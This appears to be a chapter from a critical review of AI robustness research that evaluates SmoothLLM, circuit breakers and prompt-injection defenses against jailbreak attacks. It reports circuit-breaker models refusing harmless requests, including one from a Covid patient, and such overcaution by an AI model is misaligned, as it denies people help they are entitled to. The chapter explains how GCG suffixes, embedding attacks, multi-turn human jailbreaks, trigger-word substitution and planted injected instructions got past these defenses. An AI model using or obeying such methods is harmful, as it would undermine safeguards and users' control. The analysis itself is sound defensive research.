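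The 2023 paper reported an even stranger result, that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, on a scale where a change of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other. A reviewer could have found the error in either paper by looking at a graph. Five years before the earlier of the two papers appeared, Athalye and colleagues had published the relevant check, which is that every attack must succeed if the allowed change is large enough.

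Carlini broke the 2024 defense by changing one line of its authors' evaluation code, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The line had applied BPDA, the technique from 2018, to a step where it did not belong, so the authors' attack followed bad gradients. The authors responded with new code that added a component to round pixel values. This time their test left out BPDA at a step that needed it, and Carlini again broke the defense by changing one line. The authors then mentioned a further fix. Carlini waited six weeks for its details, appealed to the program chairs without success, and published an account in early May 2024. About three weeks later the authors supplied a third version, with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

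Carlini blames the reviewers, saying they were either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it properly. This is only one side's account, from someone with a long-standing interest in the subject. But the argument about the gray square doesn't depend on this account, and it shows that the published figures were wrong.

The 2024 paper was typical of this literature in scope. It used the usual small changes, the usual norm and a decades-old dataset of handwritten digits. Gilmer's objection to such work applied as much as it had in 2018, and Carlini also writes of "toy problems" that the field has still not solved. But a wider threat model would not have fixed the test, and neither would a promise to use adaptive attacks, since the researchers had already used a tool made for that purpose. The repairs created another problem, because the paper described neither the rounding component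 nor the later changes. It specified the attacker precisely, but readers could not tell which defense the accuracy figures applied to.

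## SmoothLLM: a jailbreak defense built for character-level attacks

Most of the image defenses failed because their designers tested them badly. SmoothLLM, an early defense against jailbreaks, is instead limited by its scope. It stops the attack its designers had in mind, and they proved a guarantee for it, but the guarantee applies only to jailbreaks that changing a few characters can disable.

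SmoothLLM was designed to stop Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that another team had published earlier in 2023. GCG adds a suffix of roughly 100 characters, mostly gibberish, to a request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker uses an open-weight model's gradients to help choose the suffix, changing it piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. With default settings, this takes about 256,000 queries per suffix. The suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open-weight chat models.

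### How the defense works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the finding that these suffixes are brittle: changing a few characters usually disables them. Their defense works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the user's prompt, typically 20 or fewer.
2. Alter a share *q* of the characters in each copy at random. "Swap" edits replace scattered characters, "patch" edits replace a consecutive run, and "insert" edits add new ones.
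3. Send every copy to the model and collect the answers.
4. Have a judge program mark each answer as jailbroken or not, and take the majority verdict.
5. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

In its last step, SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken answer if the judge labels most answers jailbroken. For GCG, the judge searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as jailbroken. This rule also counts helpful answers to harmless questions as jailbroken, so SmoothLLM has to be able to return answers with that label.

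Robey and colleagues used the same judge to run the defense and to score it, so a harmful answer that contained an apology would count as a refusal in both places. When *q* was 20%, the model often replied that the text made no sense, and the judge wrongly counted those replies as successful attacks.

With more than six copies and swap edits, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters swapped, cut it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna. Defending a prompt took about four seconds, while producing an attack suffix took roughly 90 minutes. The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%, Llama 2 dropped from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% patch edits and 20 copies. With swap edits, which gave the strongest protection, accuracy dropped to 64.3%.

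### The guarantee and its assumption

Write the prompt as [*G*; *S*], where *G* is the forbidden request and *S* the suffix. Let JB be 1 if the judge marks an answer as jailbroken and 0 otherwise, and let *d*(*S*, *S′*) be the number of positions at which two suffixes differ. The suffix is k-unstable if, for every altered suffix *S′*,

$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S']))=0\iff d(S,S')\ge k$$

In words, the jailbreak fails whenever *k* or more characters of the suffix change, and works otherwise.

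Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of the copies do, and since it alters each copy independently, the probability of success is

$$\sum_{0\le j\le N/2} C(N,j)\,(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

Here *j* is the number of copies on which the attack still works, and *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With nine copies, the attack must fail on at least five, so *j* can be at most four.

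| Chance that one altered copy defeats the attack | Chance that the majority of nine does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% |

Voting makes the defense stronger if a single altered copy stops the attack more than half the time, and weaker if it does so less than half the time. At α = 0.2, one copy would stop the attack one time in five, while a vote among nine copies would stop it one time in 50.

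The k-unstable assumption is what allows anyone to calculate α. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, of which *m*ₛ form the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters *M* of them by swapping. Ignoring the small chance that it replaces a character with the same character, α is the probability that at least *k* of the alterations land in the suffix:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{C(m,M)}\sum_{i\ge k} C(m_s,i)\;C(m-m_s,\,M-i)$$

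For Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose *k* is 8. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, and at least eight of them land in the suffix about 81% of the time, so a defense using nine copies succeeds about 98% of the time. Altering 5% changes only eight characters, and all eight land in the suffix only about 1% of the time, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. A company can't know *k* in advance because it depends on the attacker's suffix.

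An attack in ordinary language may have no suitable *k*. SmoothLLM works only if its altered copies stay readable, since otherwise the model could neither recognize a dangerous request nor answer a harmless one. Robey said in Penn Engineering's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper* that if 10 characters of a 200-character prompt change, "as a human it still retains its semantic content". But readable copies also preserve a jailbreak that works through its meaning. If an attacker hides a forbidden request in a story about a teacher and a curious student, the model can still follow the story with one letter in ten wrong. α is then close to zero, and the vote lets the attack through almost every time.

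The assumption, which Robey and colleagues stated openly, is therefore a mathematical condition that excludes some attacks from the theorem's scope. Ordinary-language jailbreaks fall outside the theorem, but in their abstract they offered a defense against "jailbreaking attacks" without restricting the kind, so whether such a jailbreak counts as an in-scope break depends on which claim one uses.

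### How the claims changed between 2023 and 2025

The four researchers knew about ordinary-language attacks from the start. In the same month as the first SmoothLLM preprint, they and two other coauthors published PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. The first SmoothLLM preprint concentrated on GCG, and an early revision added PAIR.

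| Version | Attacks tested | Description in the abstract | Main result in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint, as revised | GCG, PAIR | "the first algorithm" against jailbreaks | Attack success "below one percentage point", with provable guarantees |
| 2024 preprint | GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch, AmpleGCG, adaptive GCG | "the first algorithm" against jailbreaks | "state-of-the-art" robustness to four named attacks |
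| 2025 paper in TMLR | The same | "an algorithm" against jailbreaks | "improved robustness" to the same four |

The early revision reported that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 92% to nearly 50%. Its abstract still gave an attack success rate of under one percentage point, without mentioning that this figure applied to GCG. The 2024 abstract improved on this by naming the four attacks: GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG. All but PAIR rely on suffixes, so PAIR was still the only one that used ordinary language.

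By the time Robey and colleagues published in TMLR, they had dropped both "first" and "state-of-the-art" from the abstract. Reviewers may have asked for this, or the authors may have noticed how many other defenses existed by 2025, but the abstracts don't show which. The abstract had already stopped mentioning the provable guarantee in 2024, although the theorem stayed in the paper. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the proof, still assumes a k-unstable suffix.

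The 2024 preprint also added an adaptive attack. It proves that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and concludes that GCG, which needs gradients, cannot attack it directly. Attackers of image classifiers had been getting around this kind of obstacle since 2018 by using approximate gradients, and Robey and colleagues did much the same. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and changing one character can change how many tokens a prompt contains, so the gradients from different copies have different sizes and can't be averaged. The team therefore built a substitute that altered tokens instead of characters, ran GCG against it, and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM, where they did no better than ordinary ones.

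This is only modest evidence of robustness. SmoothLLM may withstand attackers who know about it, or the substitute may have been too different from the real defense to produce good suffixes. The test also restricted the attacker to suffixes, and somebody who knew how SmoothLLM worked would probably write in plain English instead.

### Results against PAIR

The 2024 preprint compares defenses on a standard set of requests and attack prompts, with ten copies and 5% of characters altered. A perplexity filter, one of the rivals, rejects text that a language model finds very improbable. These are the attack success rates in percent:

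| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The simple filter stops GCG about as well as SmoothLLM does, without running the model ten times. SmoothLLM does better than the filter against PAIR, but its guarantee doesn't apply there, and about half of the attacks that succeeded against undefended Vicuna and GPT-4 still worked. PAIR is designed to reword its prompts against the model it is attacking, but the test apparently used ready-made prompts, so PAIR couldn't reword them against the defended model.

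Elsewhere, the preprint reports a 29-fold reduction for PAIR on GPT-3.5, compared with about sixfold here. The choice of settings probably explains the gap. For several charts, the researchers tried a range of values for *N* and *q* and plotted the best result, but a company has to choose its settings before an attack.

This exclusion matters by all three conditions set out earlier. People who try to jailbreak chatbots by hand mostly write in ordinary language, and such attacks got past SmoothLLM in its designers' tests. A company that reads the guarantee as covering jailbreaks in general would be badly wrong. SmoothLLM could still be useful as a barrier against adversarial suffixes that takes little compute to run.

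### Relaxing the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked whether real attacks are k-unstable. They took 500 harmful requests, attacked small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with GCG and PAIR, and measured how often the attacks still worked after *i* characters had changed. No sharp cutoff appeared. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap edits, the success rate closely followed the curve

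$$0.292\,e^{-0.376i}+0.013$$

It took six changed characters to bring the attack's success rate below 5%, and changing more never brought it below 1.3%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher value.

They propose a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least *k* of its characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. A cautious lower bound on α is then (1 − ε) times the earlier sum, and setting ε to zero gives back the original condition. (Their formula also has the correct first term. The 2024 SmoothLLM preprint printed *M* in place of *m*ₛ there, which would make α almost zero in the Llama 2 example.)

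Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption overly conservative, which is true only for small edits, where it treats every attack with fewer than *k* changes as successful. It is optimistic about larger edits, because it assumes that no attack survives them, and some did in the experiments.

The new certificate describes GCG more accurately, but it loses much of what makes a certificate valuable. A certificate for an image classifier covers every image within the bound, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. For the new certificate, someone has to measure ε for each combination of model, attack and type of edit, so it covers only attacks that behave like the measured sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and they warn that their curves may not carry over to other models.

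### Replacing typing errors with paraphrases

All four SmoothLLM authors also worked on a successor, SemanticSmooth, which Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They acknowledge in the abstract that earlier defenses showed promise against token-based attacks such as GCG, but that none resists attacks in ordinary language without losing too much normal performance.

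SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's copies and vote but replaces the random edits with rewrites that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. A small trained network picks the rewrites for each prompt. A summary might drop the story around a forbidden request and leave a plain question that the model refuses, but it might also keep the story, since the story is part of the meaning. Ji and colleagues report that the method withstood adaptive attacks as well as attacks prepared on undefended models, with little harm to ordinary use.

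### The 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both methods and four other input-side defenses, which act on the prompt or conversation before the model answers. They wrote down the assumption behind each defense and, before looking at the data, predicted how the results would look if ordinary-language attacks violated it. For SmoothLLM they predicted that the vote would give roughly the undefended result. They then collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open-weight models. These are the success rates in percent for the five defenses tested on single prompts:

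| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| SemanticSmooth | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes text from the end and checks what remains) | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing (masks words and has the model fill them in) | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

SmoothLLM did not reduce attack success on average. With it, 91 of 600 attacks succeeded, compared with 80 without it. Pratap and colleagues argue that it made Phi-4 less safe, suggesting that the typing errors it adds make it harder for the model to recognize a request it should refuse. The evidence that it made Phi-4 less safe is weak. The rise in attack success from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest of 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

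The audit's other results also look quite noisy. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, at least as Pratap and colleagues describe it, so it shouldn't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from zero without a defense to 11% with Erase-and-Check. Something other than the defense, perhaps random variation between runs, must explain that rise, and it could explain most of Phi-4's too. But noise of this size could not hide an effect as large as the one SmoothLLM had on GCG, so the finding that SmoothLLM gives little protection against these prompts is much more reliable.

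Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so no defense could improve their results. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite. Developers may well have trained the other four models to refuse these specific prompts, which were already public.

Pratap and colleagues note that their attacker doesn't know which defense is in place and doesn't adapt to it. They also note that they left out hardened system prompts, safety fine-tuning and output filters, and didn't measure how often the single-prompt defenses refused harmless requests. The lack of an adaptive attacker hardly affects SmoothLLM's poor result, since an attacker who knew about the defense would probably do at least as well. It matters more for the one large improvement, Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, which might not hold up against an attacker who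 planned for that defense. The audit also used no GCG suffixes, so it doesn't show whether SmoothLLM still stops the attack it was designed to stop.

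## Circuit breakers: robustness measured on single prompts

SmoothLLM changes the prompt, while circuit breakers change the model itself so that an answer becomes incoherent once it starts to contain something harmful, whatever prompt led to it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented the method at NeurIPS in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and claimed that it works even against attacks not used in its training.

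### How the training works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and passes it to the next layer. Zou and colleagues reasoned that jailbreaks take countless forms, but a model that writes instructions for a bomb produces much the same representations whichever jailbreak was used. If training disrupts those representations, the defender doesn't need to foresee the jailbreak.

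Their technique, Representation Rerouting, uses two collections of text. One contains harmful requests and answers, which an uncensored language model wrote. The other contains text that the model should keep handling as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, they added examples of refusals to the second collection. They also added harmful answers without the requests to the first, so that the training would cover cases where the model has already failed to refuse.

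During training, they compare the new model with a frozen copy of the original. Let *r*(*x*) be the original model's representation of a text *x*, and *r′*(*x*) the new model's. For a harmful text *h*, training tries to reduce

$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{r'(h)\cdot r(h)}{\|r'(h)\|\,\|r(h)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing it turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction. Because of the maximum with zero, training doesn't push the representation past a right angle.

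For a harmless text *s*, training tries to reduce the distance between the two representations, which keeps them in place:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\|r'(s)-r(s)\|$$

After *t* of *T* training steps, the combined loss is

$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harm}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α is a constant. At first nearly all the weight is on disrupting harmful text, and by the last step the two terms count equally.

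Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Under attack, the resulting model often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless or repetitive text. Unlike SmoothLLM, circuit breakers require no extra computation when the model runs.

### The reported results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open-weight models, with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods. Cygnet belongs to Gray Swan AI, the company where most of them worked. These are the attack success rates in percent:

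| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (automated search for prompts) | 93.4 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP-T (reused prompts written by a language model) | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0 |
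| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Altered internal representations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The average fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3, while scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and described the last two attacks in the table as stand-ins for worst-case assumptions about the attacker. They also reported large reductions for a model that reads images and for one that uses software tools.

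The table is good evidence that the protection carries over between attacks. For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG. GCG succeeded slightly less often against that model than against the one with circuit breakers (7.8% against 11.2%), but prefilling succeeded far more often (46.9% against 4.9%).

Protection carried over less well between kinds of harm. After Llama 3 was trained only on texts about cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4% of the time for cybercrime requests and 51% of the time for chemical and biological ones. A developer therefore has to know in advance which kinds of harmful answers to prevent, though not which attacks to expect.

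### What the tests left out

Each language-model test consisted of one request and one answer. In their conclusion, Zou and colleagues limit the claim to "single-turn conversations that we focus on", but in the abstract they write, without this limit, that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". The abstract of the SmoothLLM paper was also broader than its theorem.

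The limitation was already in the July 2024 preprint, five months before the conference. The omission was also common at the time. The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists single-turn data and testing only the model's most likely answer among the usual flaws of safety evaluations.

The paper also left out attacks adapted to the defense. GCG and the embedding attack both aim for an agreeable opening phrase such as "Sure, here is". This is a reasonable goal against a model that either refuses or complies. But a model with circuit breakers can begin with that phrase and then produce gibberish, so the attack may reach its goal without getting a harmful answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve language-model defenses, describes evaluation with weak optimization attacks as typical.

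Thompson and Sklar (2024) raised this issue in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* within days of the code's release. They changed the phrase the attack aimed for and got a harmful answer with the fourth one they tried. A critic objected in the public discussion of their post that they had tuned the attack on one request and reported success on that same request. The objection is fair for any estimate of how often the attack works, but one success is enough to show that the choice of phrase matters.

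Finally, none of the attacks retrained the models, although both are open-weight.

### A missing baseline

Another objection was that Zou and colleagues should have compared their method with a simpler one called probing. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued this publicly soon after the first preprint appeared in June 2024. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations and flags harmful content, so that the system can stop the answer. If circuit breakers work because harmful content is detectable in the model's internal representations, a probe might do the same job without changing the model. Roger put a 70% probability on well-made probes matching or beating circuit breakers, given the same data.

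One of the paper's authors replied that the team had thought of trying detection but hadn't got around to it, and might run a probe that weekend and update the paper. The July preprint includes the comparison. Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same texts, and set them to refuse harmless requests about as often as the models with circuit breakers did. These are average attack success rates in percent over five kinds of test, from plain requests to the embedding attack:

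| Defense | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2 | 3.1 |

Roger judged the probes better than any baseline in the first preprint, but they did worse than circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the probes also had an easier test, because the attacker didn't know about them or try to fool them.

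Roger then spent a day running experiments with the released code and publicly conceded that the prediction was wrong. Roger had also expected attacks to work much better when the adversarial text came before the request instead of after it, but found no significant difference. Roger still expected probes to perform equally well if somebody spent as much effort on them, and remained doubtful about Cygnet, whose weights were not public.

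This exchange did much of what peer review is supposed to do. An outsider pointed out a missing comparison, the authors ran it, and the outsider checked the result and changed position. The reason for the revision is unusually clear, because an author announced it beforehand and the acknowledgments thank Roger for feedback. In a small change from the July preprint, the published version drops the statement in the table's caption that neural-network probes "can approach the performance" of circuit breakers, although the figures are the same. Neither version shows why. The exchange was also narrow, since the added experiments compared two defenses on single prompts and did not test a wider range of attackers.

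### A stronger attack on the input embeddings

A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Typing a prompt can only produce the embeddings of real tokens, but an attacker who has the model's weights can feed in any numbers and adjust them using gradients. Zou and colleagues reported that, with circuit breakers in place, this attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to Mistral and 9.6% of requests to Llama 3.

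Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100%. They first changed the optimization method and the starting point, which increased the success rate considerably without extra computation. They then generated several answers for each attack instead of one, which produced the rest of the increase.

This is an in-scope break. Zou and colleagues had evaluated the embedding attack and presented the low rates as evidence of worst-case robustness, even though their table's caption calls the attack an "unrealistically strong threat model". They hadn't limited the number of answers an attacker may generate, so their claim also covers the larger attack budget. As with many image defenses, the threat model included the attacker, but the original test was too weak.

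Schwinn and Geisler stress that the weakness isn't unique to circuit breakers, since the same attack also reached 100% on ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. The attack adds little practical risk, because users of a hosted chatbot can't supply embeddings and people who have the weights can retrain the model instead. But it casts doubt on Zou and colleagues' explanation that circuit breakers work by removing a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs". Its success suggests that the ability was still there and that the training had made it harder to reach.

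### An attack that rewards harmful answers

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, corrected the mismatch between the attack's goal and the attacker's. Standard GCG looks for the prompt *x* that makes a fixed opening *y*\* most likely:

$$\max_x\ P(y^*\mid x)$$

They replaced this with the average harmfulness *R* of the answers *y* that the model itself gives:

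$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

To estimate the average, the attack repeatedly generates a few answers and has a judge model score them. It then changes the prompt to make the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. An answer that opens agreeably but continues with gibberish gets no credit. Each step takes roughly two to ten times as long as a step of standard GCG.

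The paper's abstract reports that the new objective increased success against circuit breakers from 2% to 50%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 2% refers to all 200 test requests and the 50% to a subset for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded. In that experiment, the attack also started from the harmful answers that the undefended model had given. The results on all 200 requests allow a fairer comparison:

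| What the attack maximizes | Opening it starts from | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the opening | Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Likelihood of the opening | Tailored to Llama 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Harmfulness of the answers | Standard | 73% | 23% |
| Harmfulness of the answers | Tailored to Llama 3 | 81% | 48% |

Changing the objective alone raised success from 2% to 23%, and a better opening accounts for most of the remaining increase. The tailored opening also increased standard GCG's success rate sevenfold, which supports Thompson and Sklar's suspicion.

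This break is also in scope. The attacker has the same white-box access as in the original GCG test and adds the same kind of suffix to a single prompt. The attack's objective was new, but Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness to unseen attacks.

The exact success rates are less certain than the fact that the attacks broke the defense. Geisler and colleagues used the same judge to guide the attack and to score it, so the attack may partly have exploited the judge's errors. They found no systematic problem in a random sample of answers, but they note that models with circuit breakers often begin to stutter late in an answer, which could make some of the "successful" answers useless. The way answers are judged can change the measured rate a great deal. When Roger reran the embedding attack on 50 prompts, an automatic judge counted half of the attacks as successful, compared with 9.6% in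 the paper. Roger later attributed the gap to relying on that judge alone, since Zou and colleagues had also checked its verdicts by hand.

### People who take several turns

In mid-2024, the company Scale AI paid experienced testers to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. The testers couldn't see the weights or the probabilities of possible answers, and they couldn't prefill answers. They could, however, keep talking. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, describe the procedure:

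1. A tester has up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer to one of 240 HarmBench requests.
2. If the tester only partly succeeds, a second tester starts again from scratch.
3. A reviewer checks every apparent success. If the reviewer rejects it, another tester tries, and a second reviewer checks the result.
4. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, screens the successes that the reviewers have approved and can only remove some.

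Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three defenses whose weights were public. These are the success rates in percent:

| Defense | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DeRTa (trains the model to refuse partway through an answer) | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
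| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

The combined figure counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked on it. The zeros for Cygnet come from Zou and colleagues' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result because the system prompts may have differed. Still, Cygnet ranked as the safest of the four under automated attacks, while people broke it more often than the plain version with circuit breakers. Roger had given even odds that somebody would find good text-only jailbreaks within three months for whichever version was available through an API, and the testers had found them by early August.

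Li and colleagues published the successful jailbreaks as a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The dataset also includes conversations that recovered knowledge from a model after unlearning. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. A successful jailbreak of the model with circuit breakers took 14 minutes on average.

The large gap between 8.3% and 51.7% may not come only from the number of turns. The testers were people, up to three of them could work on each request, and they could adjust how random the model's answers were. Li and colleagues did not restrict any testers to a single turn, so their results can't separate the effect of conversation from that of human skill. They also report no human results for Llama 3 without a defense, so although the study shows that people can often get past circuit breakers, we can't tell how much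 harder the defense made their job.

The testers' comments offer a possible explanation. Several noticed that particular words set off the gibberish, and they got further by using substitutes. One said that even an ordinary question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Zou and colleagues had assumed that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack used to get it. If substitute words avoid the circuit breaker, that assumption is at least partly wrong. Roger had also noticed that the defended Llama 3 usually refused harmful requests outright rather than breaking off midway, which suggests that it relies heavily on recognizing harmful prompts. A conversation in which each message looks harmless would give it less to recognize.

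This break is out of scope by the wording of the paper's conclusion, where Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations. A reader who had only the abstract could reasonably call it in scope. Excluding multi-turn conversations also meets all three conditions for an exclusion that matters: every chatbot user can send a second message, people who did so defeated the defense about half the time, and a company can't rely on the single-prompt figures to protect a chat service. The claim has also appeared without the limitation. In *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where three of the paper's authors worked, wrote that circuit breakers "can prevent AI models from behaving dangerously".

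### How much protection remains

The claim that circuit breakers greatly reduce the success of ordinary automated attacks on single prompts has held up well, but the broader claim that they work regardless of the attack has not. Li and colleagues independently tested six attacks, and none succeeded more than 5.4% of the time. Circuit breakers also give some protection against much stronger attacks by someone who has the model's weights. They reduced the success rate of the best attack by Geisler and colleagues from 81% of requests to 48%.

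Circuit breakers also make models refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured this on 500 real conversations from the WildChat collection, where Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Thompson and Sklar found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. In one of their examples, the model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law".

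The two results are compatible, because few ordinary conversations contain alarming words. Which one matters more depends on the users. A general assistant would rarely run into the problem, while a service for nurses or security researchers might run into it often. The OR-Bench result also affects how to interpret the attack success rates. One of the post's authors pointed out in the discussion that the easiest way to stop more attacks is to make a model "more jumpy", and some of the reported improvement may have come from that. The same author still called the paper a major step forward in adversarial defense.

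## Prompt injection defenses tested on fixed lists of attacks

Several of the attacks on circuit breakers were tuned to the model they targeted, but much of the research on prompt injection has relied on an easier test, a fixed list of attack texts.

Suppose a traveler asks an AI assistant to summarize a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has added a line telling any AI that reads it to mention the hotel's cat, Biscuit. If the summary mentions Biscuit, the prompt injection has worked. The model receives the traveler's request and the reviews as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words come from its user. Mentioning a cat is harmless, but many assistants are now agents, which can use tools such as email, calendars and bank transfers, and a stranger's line in a document could trigger any of these.

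The injected instruction may also look ordinary. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a document. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't help much, because the danger depends on where the request comes from.

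### Four kinds of defense and the attackers they assume

The simplest defenses add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, marks the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything in it. One version puts special symbols at the start and end of the document, another puts a symbol between words, and a third encodes the whole document in a form that capable models can still read. The attacker in their tests can plant text in a document, but all 1,000 test documents contain variations on a single instruction to forget the task and reply with one keyword. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from over 50% to under 2%. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily get around the start and end symbols by inserting more of them, so at least that version assumes an attacker who doesn't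 know the defense.

Other researchers train the model itself. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end to separate each query into a prompt and data, and trains the model to treat the two differently. The paper claims that these models are secure against a wide range of handwritten injections, including adaptive ones. It claims only an improvement against attacks found by optimization.

A filter is a separate program that checks the outside text and blocks anything suspicious. In 2024 the security company Protect AI released a well-known one, a small language model trained to recognize injections. The company offered it as a download without a paper describing a threat model, so readers have to infer which attacker it had in mind. Nasr and colleagues say filters of this type learn from a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, which suggests the company expected attackers to write much the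 same things as earlier attackers did.

The last kind of defense relies on keeping part of its method secret from the attacker. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice on the same outside text, first with the user's request and then with a neutral one, for example a request for a summary. If both runs produce a similar tool call, such as an email to the same stranger, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON stops the agent. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the neutral request.

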